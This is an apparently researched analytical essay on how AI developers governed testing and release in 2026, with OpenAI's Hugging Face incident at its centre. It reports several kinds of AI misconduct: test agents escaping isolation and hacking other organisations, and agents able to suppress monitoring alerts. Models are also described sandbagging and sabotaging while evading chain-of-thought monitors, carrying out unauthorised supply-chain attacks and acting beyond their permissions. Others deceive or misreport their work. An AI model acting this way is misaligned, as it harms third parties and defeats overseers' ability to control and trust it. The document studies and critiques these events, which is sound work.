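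The states are suing under laws against misleading consumers and public nuisance law, so they do not need a special law on AI. They want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026) says they also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. That demand concerns one of the dangers in OpenAI's framework and has little to do with a teenager's conversations. California's suit in November concerned the cyberattacks that OpenAI's models carried out during tests.

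OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that no system is perfect and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* These measures are relevant to whether ChatGPT is safe now, but they are a weaker answer to complaints about conversations from before OpenAI introduced them.

On 30 October, sixteen days after the states sued, OpenAI announced further limits. ChatGPT already had rules against helping anyone plan violence. It would now also withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers, even if a question seemed harmless. For users of all ages, it would give less detail about past mass attacks, such as how the attackers got their weapons. It would be able to end conversations in which someone appeared fixated on violence, and OpenAI might suspend the account after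 several such conversations. The company was also working on telling parents when it suspended a teenager's account for this reason.

The new limits closely match the allegations about violence, but the lawsuits were probably not their only cause, because OpenAI had already said in April that it was improving how ChatGPT recognised warning signs in long conversations. The April post does not show that the restrictions on descriptions of past attacks were already planned, since it mentions only leaving out instructions that could help someone commit violence. OpenAI announced those restrictions more than eight months after Tumbler Ridge and expected to begin introducing them within weeks.

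OpenAI also promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with updates every six months. TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* says the report will include anonymised examples and data. If the data cover false alarms and missed threats, outsiders could begin to check whether the rules on alerting police work.

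## The test incidents of 2026 and the rules that followed

The ChatGPT lawsuits concern a product that OpenAI had already released, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked another company during an internal test. Rules that apply only from a public launch do not cover such tests. OpenAI already had some safeguards for its research, including an isolated test environment and partial monitoring. Over the next four months, it paused training twice, extended the monitoring, began requiring written safety arguments and agreed to give outside evaluators access to its systems.

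### The attack on Hugging Face

AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. Agents are systems that work through long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's August report dates the attack to 11–13 July. About 700 agents took part, according to allegations summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

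The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had never intended to release the prototype, and that all the evidence suggested the models were trying to do well on the test. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion and stopped it on their own systems. It is less clear who at OpenAI noticed, and when. OpenAI wrote in July that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's staff saw something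 odd but did not recognise it as an attack on another company. In either case, Hugging Face had begun to contain the attack before the two companies' teams were in contact.

### The rules before July

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only for models rated "Critical". Since December 2025, the company had been planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, *OpenAI*, Bloomberg, 2025). OpenAI first announced that a model might be "Critical" on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company says that model, Astra, had no part in the attack. The July test therefore seems to have fallen below the "Critical" level.

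The framework treated a "High" model as dangerous mainly once other people could use it. That makes sense for biological weapons, because a model needs a person's help to build one. But a model that can hack needs only a network connection to do damage, and its developer has to let it try hacking to measure that ability.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, left much the same gap. It sets out the company's practices for models covered by the EU's AI Act. It applies to models that OpenAI deploys externally, but to internal models only in some cases.

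OpenAI did have research safeguards that did not depend on these thresholds. It ran the July test in what it called a "highly isolated" environment, and it monitored part of its research. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that this monitoring had concentrated on internal deployment and on its most advanced runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results. It had considered these the riskiest activities. The monitoring was "not applied to all inference and training runs using tools", where inference means running a model to produce output.

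The July test was poorly suited to lighter supervision. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block hacking in its public products and had made the models less likely to refuse. This was reasonable, as it had been with gpt-oss, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. But it left the company dependent on isolation to contain the models and on monitoring to catch them if they got out.

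OpenAI had already seen a model misbehave in internal use earlier in 2026, when it gave some staff access to one trained for long-running tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model failed in ways that its pre-deployment tests had not captured. The company paused access. Before restoring limited access, it turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions, monitored whole sequences of its actions and gave users more control.

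OpenAI presents this as evidence for iterative deployment. Taken alone, the episode supports that claim, because a small group encountered the failures and the company then withdrew the model and improved it. But on 21 July, the day after publishing that account, OpenAI disclosed that it had intentionally left these safeguards off during the hacking test that led to the attack, although it had them in place for staff who used its models.

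### What OpenAI changed

| Date in 2026 | Measure |
|---|---|
| July, after the attack | OpenAI stops research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet, then lets them resume case by case |
| 7 August | Internal work on Astra must meet stricter security or stop; OpenAI must monitor all use of Astra with tools |
| 18 August (announced) | A two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models meant for deployment; the largest planned run stays on hold; monitoring becomes mandatory for all reinforcement learning and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
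| 28 August | The largest run restarts |
| September | Astra must pass tests of its behaviour before wider internal use |
| 20 September | A new incident leads OpenAI to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes guidelines for safety cases in training |
| 1 October | Training resumes without internet access |
| 9 November | Every research job that uses agents must have an approved safety case |
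| Week of 16 November | OpenAI names four outside evaluators |
| 18 November | OpenAI describes a three-stage process, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage |

OpenAI told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of a general urgency to raise standards. OpenAI's account is partly right, because the measures had two different causes.

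OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because of a rule it already had. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as a requirement of the Preparedness Framework, whose first version, in 2023, already limited the development of "critical" models. OpenAI wrote the rule years in advance and applied it before release, even though the delay set the company back. This is one of the better examples of developers working in the order they claim to follow.

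The halt to research jobs in July was a reaction to the attack, since OpenAI dates it to immediately afterward. The wider monitoring also closely matches what went wrong. OpenAI had already monitored some tool-using runs, but it made the wider coverage mandatory only after agents in a test had attacked another company. The two-week pause is harder to attribute to one cause. OpenAI used it to harden its research environments and extend the monitoring, and cited both the attack and Astra as reasons for urgency. According to Fortune, it was the first time the company had paused any of its AI development over safety.

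OpenAI paused its largest planned run for longer. On 18 August it was still running smaller experiments to gather evidence about the model's behaviour, and it restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that a significant number of other Astra jobs remained paused in mid-August until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments, and that OpenAI gave safety research priority in the move.

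OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers, though the figure varies a lot between jobs. The company also accepted interruptions, because staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The extra computing and the interruptions may help explain why OpenAI had not monitored everything earlier, although the company says this was because it concentrated on the riskiest work.

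Some evidence suggests that the extra monitoring would have helped. When OpenAI replayed the record of the July attack with its new system, the system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This result probably overstates how well the system works, because OpenAI ran the experiment itself on an attack it had already studied. A replay also cannot show how quickly staff would have acted on the alert.

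### The September pause

A less artificial test came on 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced the wider monitoring. A research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Business Today reports that the monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later, while the run was still going on.

But the isolation had failed again. In August, OpenAI had described network controls meant to prevent any single compromise from giving a model unauthorised internet access. It was still introducing them then, so the September run may not have had all of them. Even so, the company had already restarted its largest training run when it found that one of its models could still get out of isolation.

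OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that TechCrunch linked the pause to a series of security incidents. OpenAI later cited the pause as a decision it had made despite the competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. It also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from release that autumn.

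During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred. OpenAI announced this on 23 October, more than three weeks later, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not question whether the fixes were sufficient before training resumed.

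### Safety cases for training

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write them for aircraft and nuclear plants. The developer has to explain why the evidence shows that the risk is acceptable, so a list of completed tests is not enough.

The idea was available to AI companies well before the attack. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted training as part of development. A safety case for the July test would have had to address what would stop the models if they got out of the test environment.

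On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers responsible for training would answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and the company would count this in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

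The first Preparedness Framework left launch decisions to the chief executive, whereas a veto lets one cautious manager stop a training run without persuading the others. All the managers still work for a company that wants the run to succeed, so linking safety to their performance reviews is a sensible addition, provided the reviews do not reward speed more.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists other recommendations, including checking training data by hand, keeping records that agents cannot alter, and tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested. The newspaper also notes OpenAI's caveat that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

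Six weeks later, on 12 November, Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI had gone further and now required every research job involving agents to be linked to an approved safety case. In September the company had still called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The documents its managers approve may therefore be much weaker than the name suggests. OpenAI could show how rigorous they are by publishing one with sensitive details removed.

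On 18 November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how these measures fit together. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Models in training have no access to the live internet. The company concedes that its stronger evidence requirements slow releases.

The review before internal deployment may turn out to be the most important. IT之家 reports that staff can give a model in internal deployment access to more of the internet and to the company's messages, code and internal infrastructure. The ban on live internet access therefore covers the training stage, and after that OpenAI relies more heavily on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring. In September, OpenAI had required tests of one model's behaviour, Astra's, before broader internal use, and the November process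 applies the same principle more generally.

OpenAI appears not to have published a new Preparedness Framework by mid-November. Its *Safety* page listed no replacement among its recent posts as of 10 November. The company had announced in August that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment, and in September that it was still working on a framework for safety cases. The posts of September and November describe many new practices, but OpenAI can change a practice described in a post more easily than a framework with a public list of revisions. Outsiders must also assemble the rules from half a dozen announcements, which makes it hard to hold the company to them.

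### Outside evaluators

By 29 July, soon after the attack, OpenAI was working with METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, to assess how the models had behaved. On 22 October the two groups reported that their separate pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

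Those findings qualify the good results from September, because monitoring that works on one model's escape may fail against agents that know how to avoid it. The findings are also a good argument for outside checks, since the reviewers found new weaknesses even though OpenAI had every reason to look for them itself.

In September Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match the commitment. OpenAI also agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US president and six technology companies. By November it had signed agreements with four organisations, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes:

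- Apollo Research will look at whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI applies to its models' behaviour after the main stage of training.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish what it finds.

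Depending on the task, they can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible. The experts who tested GPT-4 before its launch appear to have had far less access. METR does its work at the stage when the September incident happened.

In ITPro's account, the agreements do not give any evaluator the power to stop a run. OpenAI also chose the evaluators, as it had chosen GPT-2's testers. METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, which suggests that METR, at least, is willing to criticise a developer that gives it access. A fairer test of the new arrangement will be whether the four evaluators publish findings that OpenAI dislikes.

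The attack was only part of the reason for bringing in outside evaluators. OpenAI had worked with outside testers for years, Anthropic had made a matching promise, and the White House accord called for independent assessment. The attack made outside evaluation more urgent and gave METR and Redwood Research an early opportunity to examine OpenAI's internal systems.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

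After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found that its Claude models had also got out of tests, breaching three organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations went back to April, so the disclosure came up to about four months after the first of them.

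OpenAI's delay of eight days was much shorter than Anthropic's, but the two figures measure different things. Hugging Face had found the attack on its systems and made it public, so OpenAI had little opportunity to stay silent. Anthropic seems to have disclosed its incidents fairly soon after discovering them, and most of its delay came before it knew about them. Slow detection is a failure of monitoring rather than candour. Requiring companies to report incidents within a fixed number of days of discovering them would do little to speed up detection.

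Meta disclosed in the first week of August that a model it was developing had reached the internet and hacked another organisation's system. It blamed a misconfiguration by an independent testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The date of the hack is not public, so outsiders cannot calculate how long Meta took to disclose it.

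ITPro has since traced misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to the same testing firm, Irregular. Because the companies shared a supplier, the incidents seem slightly less like independent evidence about each company's controls. But developers choose their testers and set the conditions for each test, and they could check that an environment is closed before putting a capable hacking model inside. The attack on Hugging Face also began in OpenAI's own research environment, so Irregular's involvement does not explain it.

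Google was not among the companies named in the account that Lieu's office published on 10 August. It may have had no such incident, or it may have had one and failed to detect or disclose it. Anthropic had been running the evaluations for months before it knew that some had reached real targets, which is a reason not to assume that Google had no incident.

Anthropic also stopped some of its work, announcing on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These pauses were narrower than OpenAI's in September, which covered its most capable models generally. They also differ from Anthropic's six-week delay in November, which it said was independent of any incident.

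The first reported incidents at all three companies arose in testing or development, which their published frameworks covered least. Each company then added safeguards or explanations after an outsider was harmed. The critics' account of 2026 is therefore largely right about controls over testing, though the developers already had some governance in place.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has ruled on the allegations.

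California says that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, both by letting agents enter other people's systems and by making misleading statements about safety. It also claims that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, because the possible harm to everyone who uses connected computers outweighs the value of the tests. IBTimes UK reports that the state wants a court order changing OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it can prove.

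The complaint says that OpenAI lost control of agents during testing on more than 80 occasions, a figure the company itself gave the state. IBTimes UK cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor escapes that harmed nobody. The total is still much larger than a reader of OpenAI's July account would have expected. On 28 July the company wrote that it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face attack, and only a small number of cases of models using exposed credentials on other services. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

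OpenAI was still reviewing its records in July, so this growth may reflect a longer search rather than concealment. California argues, however, that OpenAI is withholding information and that it answered subpoenas with public material and redacted messages. The attorney general had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

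The claim about misleading assurances will depend on exactly what OpenAI promised. California says the company assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during experimental tests. On 18 August, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored every run with tools, which would contradict a promise of constant oversight. The admission would not contradict a vaguer reassurance, such as "We build for safety at every step" in OpenAI's 2025 framework, because general statements like this give a court little to test.

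The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) includes OpenAI's fullest reply to the suit. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general. He added that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified.

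The incidents at Anthropic and Meta support the point that the problem is common. But the reply does not answer the complaint about OpenAI's own statements, since a company can mislead the public about a danger its competitors share. OpenAI's case was also unusually large, with hundreds of agents attacking one company for roughly two and a half days. The improvements Pusateri listed matter more to whether a court still needs to order changes than to whether the monitoring was adequate in July.

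According to the Associated Press, Bonta also noted that in early October, after those improvements had begun, OpenAI reported discovering that internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, its researchers found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both findings, but they give the state an argument for a continuing order because the company's main new safeguard depends on supervision.

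### Whether the attack was foreseeable

California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". A fair test of that claim uses only what people knew or had written before 11 July 2026, because almost any accident looks predictable once investigators have explained it.

The general danger was on record by 2025. In January, METR warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that tests before deployment do nothing to catch a model that misbehaves in training or internal use. It compared AI development to research on dangerous pathogens, where strict precautions begin long before anyone uses the results. In April, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed undermining safeguards among the abilities the company meant to study. By December, OpenAI was preparing for new models to pose a high risk, and in early or mid-2026 it saw a long-running model fail in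 ways its tests had missed.

OpenAI's use of an isolated test environment is further evidence that it thought a model might affect systems outside the test. The company can fairly reply that the isolation was a precaution against the danger it is accused of ignoring, and that the models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw.

This particular attack was much harder to predict. METR's examples were sabotage of research, models copying themselves out of the company's computers, and agents recruiting human supporters. Breaking into another AI company for a test result is a different kind of event, and so is cooperation among several hundred agents. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, and there seems to be no earlier public case like it.

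"Entirely" is therefore too strong, but OpenAI could have foreseen that a model built to hack might leave its test environment, and it did not need to predict the victim to watch for an escape. Its own replay suggests that wider monitoring could have given staff more than a day to respond. The company had monitored other research before July, so the lack of full coverage is harder to excuse than if the technology had not existed.

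California also alleges more specific warnings. It says that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had left the test environment and were using other organisations' resources, and that in June OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites. If staff saw those signs and carried on, the company knowingly accepted the danger, but if they missed them, the cause was probably the incomplete monitoring that OpenAI described in August.

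## Models restricted or withheld in 2026

OpenAI's controls on testing failed in July 2026, but the best evidence that a developer can act before release also comes from that year. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April. In September OpenAI restricted the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra and then cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Both companies cited safety. The three decisions differ in how much the company held back and in whether a written rule required it to.

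### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its first Mythos model a limited release in April. Dario Amodei said the company first had models of that class about two months earlier. Mythos models became generally available months after the limited release.

No written rule seems to have compelled Anthropic. It had rewritten its policy in February, and its remaining promises to delay depended on what its competitors did. Anthropic therefore made the decision alone and could have decided otherwise. The case is good evidence of what the company was willing to do, but it does little to show that its framework could bind it.

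The head start lasted between five and seven months, depending on which models count as comparable. OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra in September, though without its full hacking abilities. In November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1, which had come close in hacking to Mythos 5, a later model than the Preview. From then on, anyone could download a model close to the one Anthropic had restricted, at least by that measure.

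### What tests of GPT-6 Astra found

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had "Critical" hacking ability, as defined in its framework. It had come to that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, its best released model, only "High". A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal.

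OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, made the rating definite. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and in the process it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

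Experts then tried Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, it built a file that, when opened, broke out of the protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

Those two examples fall short of the "many" critical systems in the definition, so OpenAI either had further results or read its definition strictly. In both cases it accepted a label it could have disputed, and the label made the release slower and more expensive.

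### Whether the standard came before the model

OpenAI wrote the definition of "Critical" that it applied to Astra long before it had the model. The definition dates from April 2025, almost sixteen months before the August tests. But OpenAI had not yet decided which safeguards a model at that level would need. Its framework instead required the company to "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

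| What the April 2025 framework required at "Critical" | What OpenAI did with Astra |
|---|---|
| Halt development until the company has specified a standard for safeguards | From 7 August, paused the work that did not meet stricter controls and continued the rest |
| Have adequate safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release | Tightened isolation, protected the weights and monitored the model's use of tools; many jobs were still waiting for secure environments on 18 August |
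| Reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently before release | Declared the safeguards sufficient on 1 September and began the release on 3 September |
| The Safety Advisory Group recommends, OpenAI's leadership decides and a board committee oversees | Announced the decisions in the company's name |

OpenAI's framework required it to stop, but the company only slowed down. Axios understated the requirement by describing it as a slowdown.

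OpenAI has two possible defences. The first is that on 7 August it had concluded only that it could not rule out "Critical". It made the formal designation on 1 September, in the same post that explained what it required of such models. The second is that the rule requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified a standard, and the list of controls it published on 7 August might count as one.

Neither defence is fully convincing. A company that suspects its model can break into hardened systems has nearly as much reason for caution as one that is certain, and Anthropic had reasoned this way when it applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. If a developer has to halt only once it is certain, it can postpone the halt by testing more slowly. As for the list of 7 August, OpenAI later wrote that it had kept larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold while it "established higher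 bars" for their security, so the standard was evidently still incomplete well into August.

On a literal reading of the rule, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra for up to about three weeks. It stopped only the parts it considered unsafe. That may well have been the better policy, because a company cannot test safeguards on a model without running it. But the first time the rule applied, OpenAI followed its purpose more closely than its wording, and no outsider had a say in that decision.

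OpenAI's 2023 framework limited development more strictly in one way, because the company could continue only if the safeguards worked. The 2025 halt ends once OpenAI has written down what the safeguards should be. A separate clause still requires adequate protection during development but sets no numerical standard for it.

OpenAI therefore set the threshold before it had the model and, judging by the public record, set the standard for safeguards afterwards. It may have had an internal standard earlier, but on 18 August it wrote that it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

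### Who could use Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first warning and two days after the formal designation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, some organisations got access on 3 September, and developers using OpenAI's, Microsoft's or Amazon's services and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. Most of the model therefore reached the public quickly.

OpenAI restricted the hacking abilities for longer. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would have the most advanced tools. OpenAI planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. Other customers got a version trained to refuse such work. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and account monitoring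 would have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

When OpenAI released the next Astra in November, more than two months after the first release, it was tightening access to the version with fewer refusals. It planned to offer that version only to a smaller group, approved separately under the name Daybreak Red, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

The other danger was that Astra might attack something without being asked. To test for this, OpenAI modified the hardest tasks from the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, so that a model could either do its assigned work or try to break into the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break into them in 56% of its attempts at the tasks, and Astra never did.

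The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before public release in simulations where the model could carry out a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed such an attack without authorisation in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes did so after being told that the target was off limits. In some runs it reasoned that it did not have permission for an action but took it anyway, for example because it judged the action harmless.

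The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it cautioned that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. Still, the two results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that Astra stays within its limits better than its predecessor. One possible explanation is that OpenAI based its trap on a known failure and had focused on this kind of behaviour in training, so Astra may have learned to avoid that situation without learning to respect limits in general.

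That would make monitoring more important, and OpenAI extended it to all of Astra's tool use for customers. Some of this monitoring reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI stressed that this happened mainly when it told the model to hide, and that Astra broke security rules less often overall.

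OpenAI was candid in publishing this. The disclosure also shows that the company released its first "Critical" model knowing that one of its main safeguards had become less reliable. OpenAI's leadership was responsible for judging whether the remaining risk was small enough.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. On 28 September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission for without asking. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model would use outside tools when this was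 unsafe.

GPT-6.1 had these faults but was also better at avoiding "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. People want an agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle, but some obstacles, such as a request for permission, are deliberate. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to find the right balance between persisting and stopping.

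After a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users, OpenAI promised to let deception and unreliability block a launch. That promise fits the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 better than the dangerous abilities in the Preparedness Framework do. OpenAI had already released a "Critical" model that month, and its complaint about GPT-6.1 concerned the model's conduct. If OpenAI was applying that promise, a rule it wrote after one product failed stopped another before anyone outside the company could use it, which is how iterative deployment is supposed to work.

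OpenAI made the decision itself. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but OpenAI has not publicly defined that bar. In November OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back. It said the Safety Advisory Group "may" review such judgements and a board committee may oversee them, so it is unclear whether either did so here. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit but objects, as critics had over GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4, to a private company making such a decision alone. The same people could have made the opposite decision on the same evidence, and outsiders might never have heard about the test results.

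After cancelling GPT-6.1, OpenAI kept the underlying model for further work and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*. The release came 50 days after news of the cancellation, and between two and a half and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have been released.

It is hard to tell how much safer the replacement is. In the passages thezvi quotes from its system card, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, which seems similar to one of the faults that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some of them it was better at evading the monitors. Because OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 Astra, these results do not show how far the company had corrected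 GPT-6.1.

### Money, computing power and the July attack

A company can restrict a model for reasons other than safety. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. Selected customers might pay well for capabilities unavailable to others. Calling a model too dangerous to release publicly also advertises its power, and some researchers suspected OpenAI of doing this with GPT-2.

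Commercial motives only partly explain the restriction on Astra's hacking abilities. OpenAI warned that the extra checks would slow or stop some legitimate work, including the defensive work it wanted to sell. It also could not charge for GPT-6.1, which it withheld, and news of the cancellation came a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that by mid-November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some programming tests and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed Astra on an independent index of overall ability.

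However, OpenAI may have given up little by skipping a model if it already expected a better and cheaper one within weeks. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, gives OpenAI's figures for a test of professional work, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. Expecting such a model would have made the cautious decision easier, but it does not explain the particular faults that Jain described.

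Developers may also limit a release because they are short of computing power, since a large new model is expensive to run. This could have contributed to the limited release of Mythos Preview. It is a poor explanation for Astra, because OpenAI offered the model to all its paying users within days and used more computing power to monitor what they did with it.

Google restricted first access to Gemini 4 Argon in 2026, and Meta delayed a Muse model. Neither step is strong evidence of safety governance by itself, because companies often offer expensive products to a few customers first and delay launches for many reasons. Either step would count alongside the Astra decisions only if it was based on a test result or a written rule.

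The July attack probably influenced OpenAI's two decisions. The company based one of its tests of Astra directly on that attack, and releasing an agent that exceeds its permissions would have been much more embarrassing in September than in June. In that sense, OpenAI acted before release partly because it had already failed in testing. But its framework had provided for special treatment of "Critical" models since 2023, so it did not need the attack to establish that principle.

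Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview is harder to explain as a response to incidents, because it came three months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before Anthropic knew that its own models had escaped from tests.

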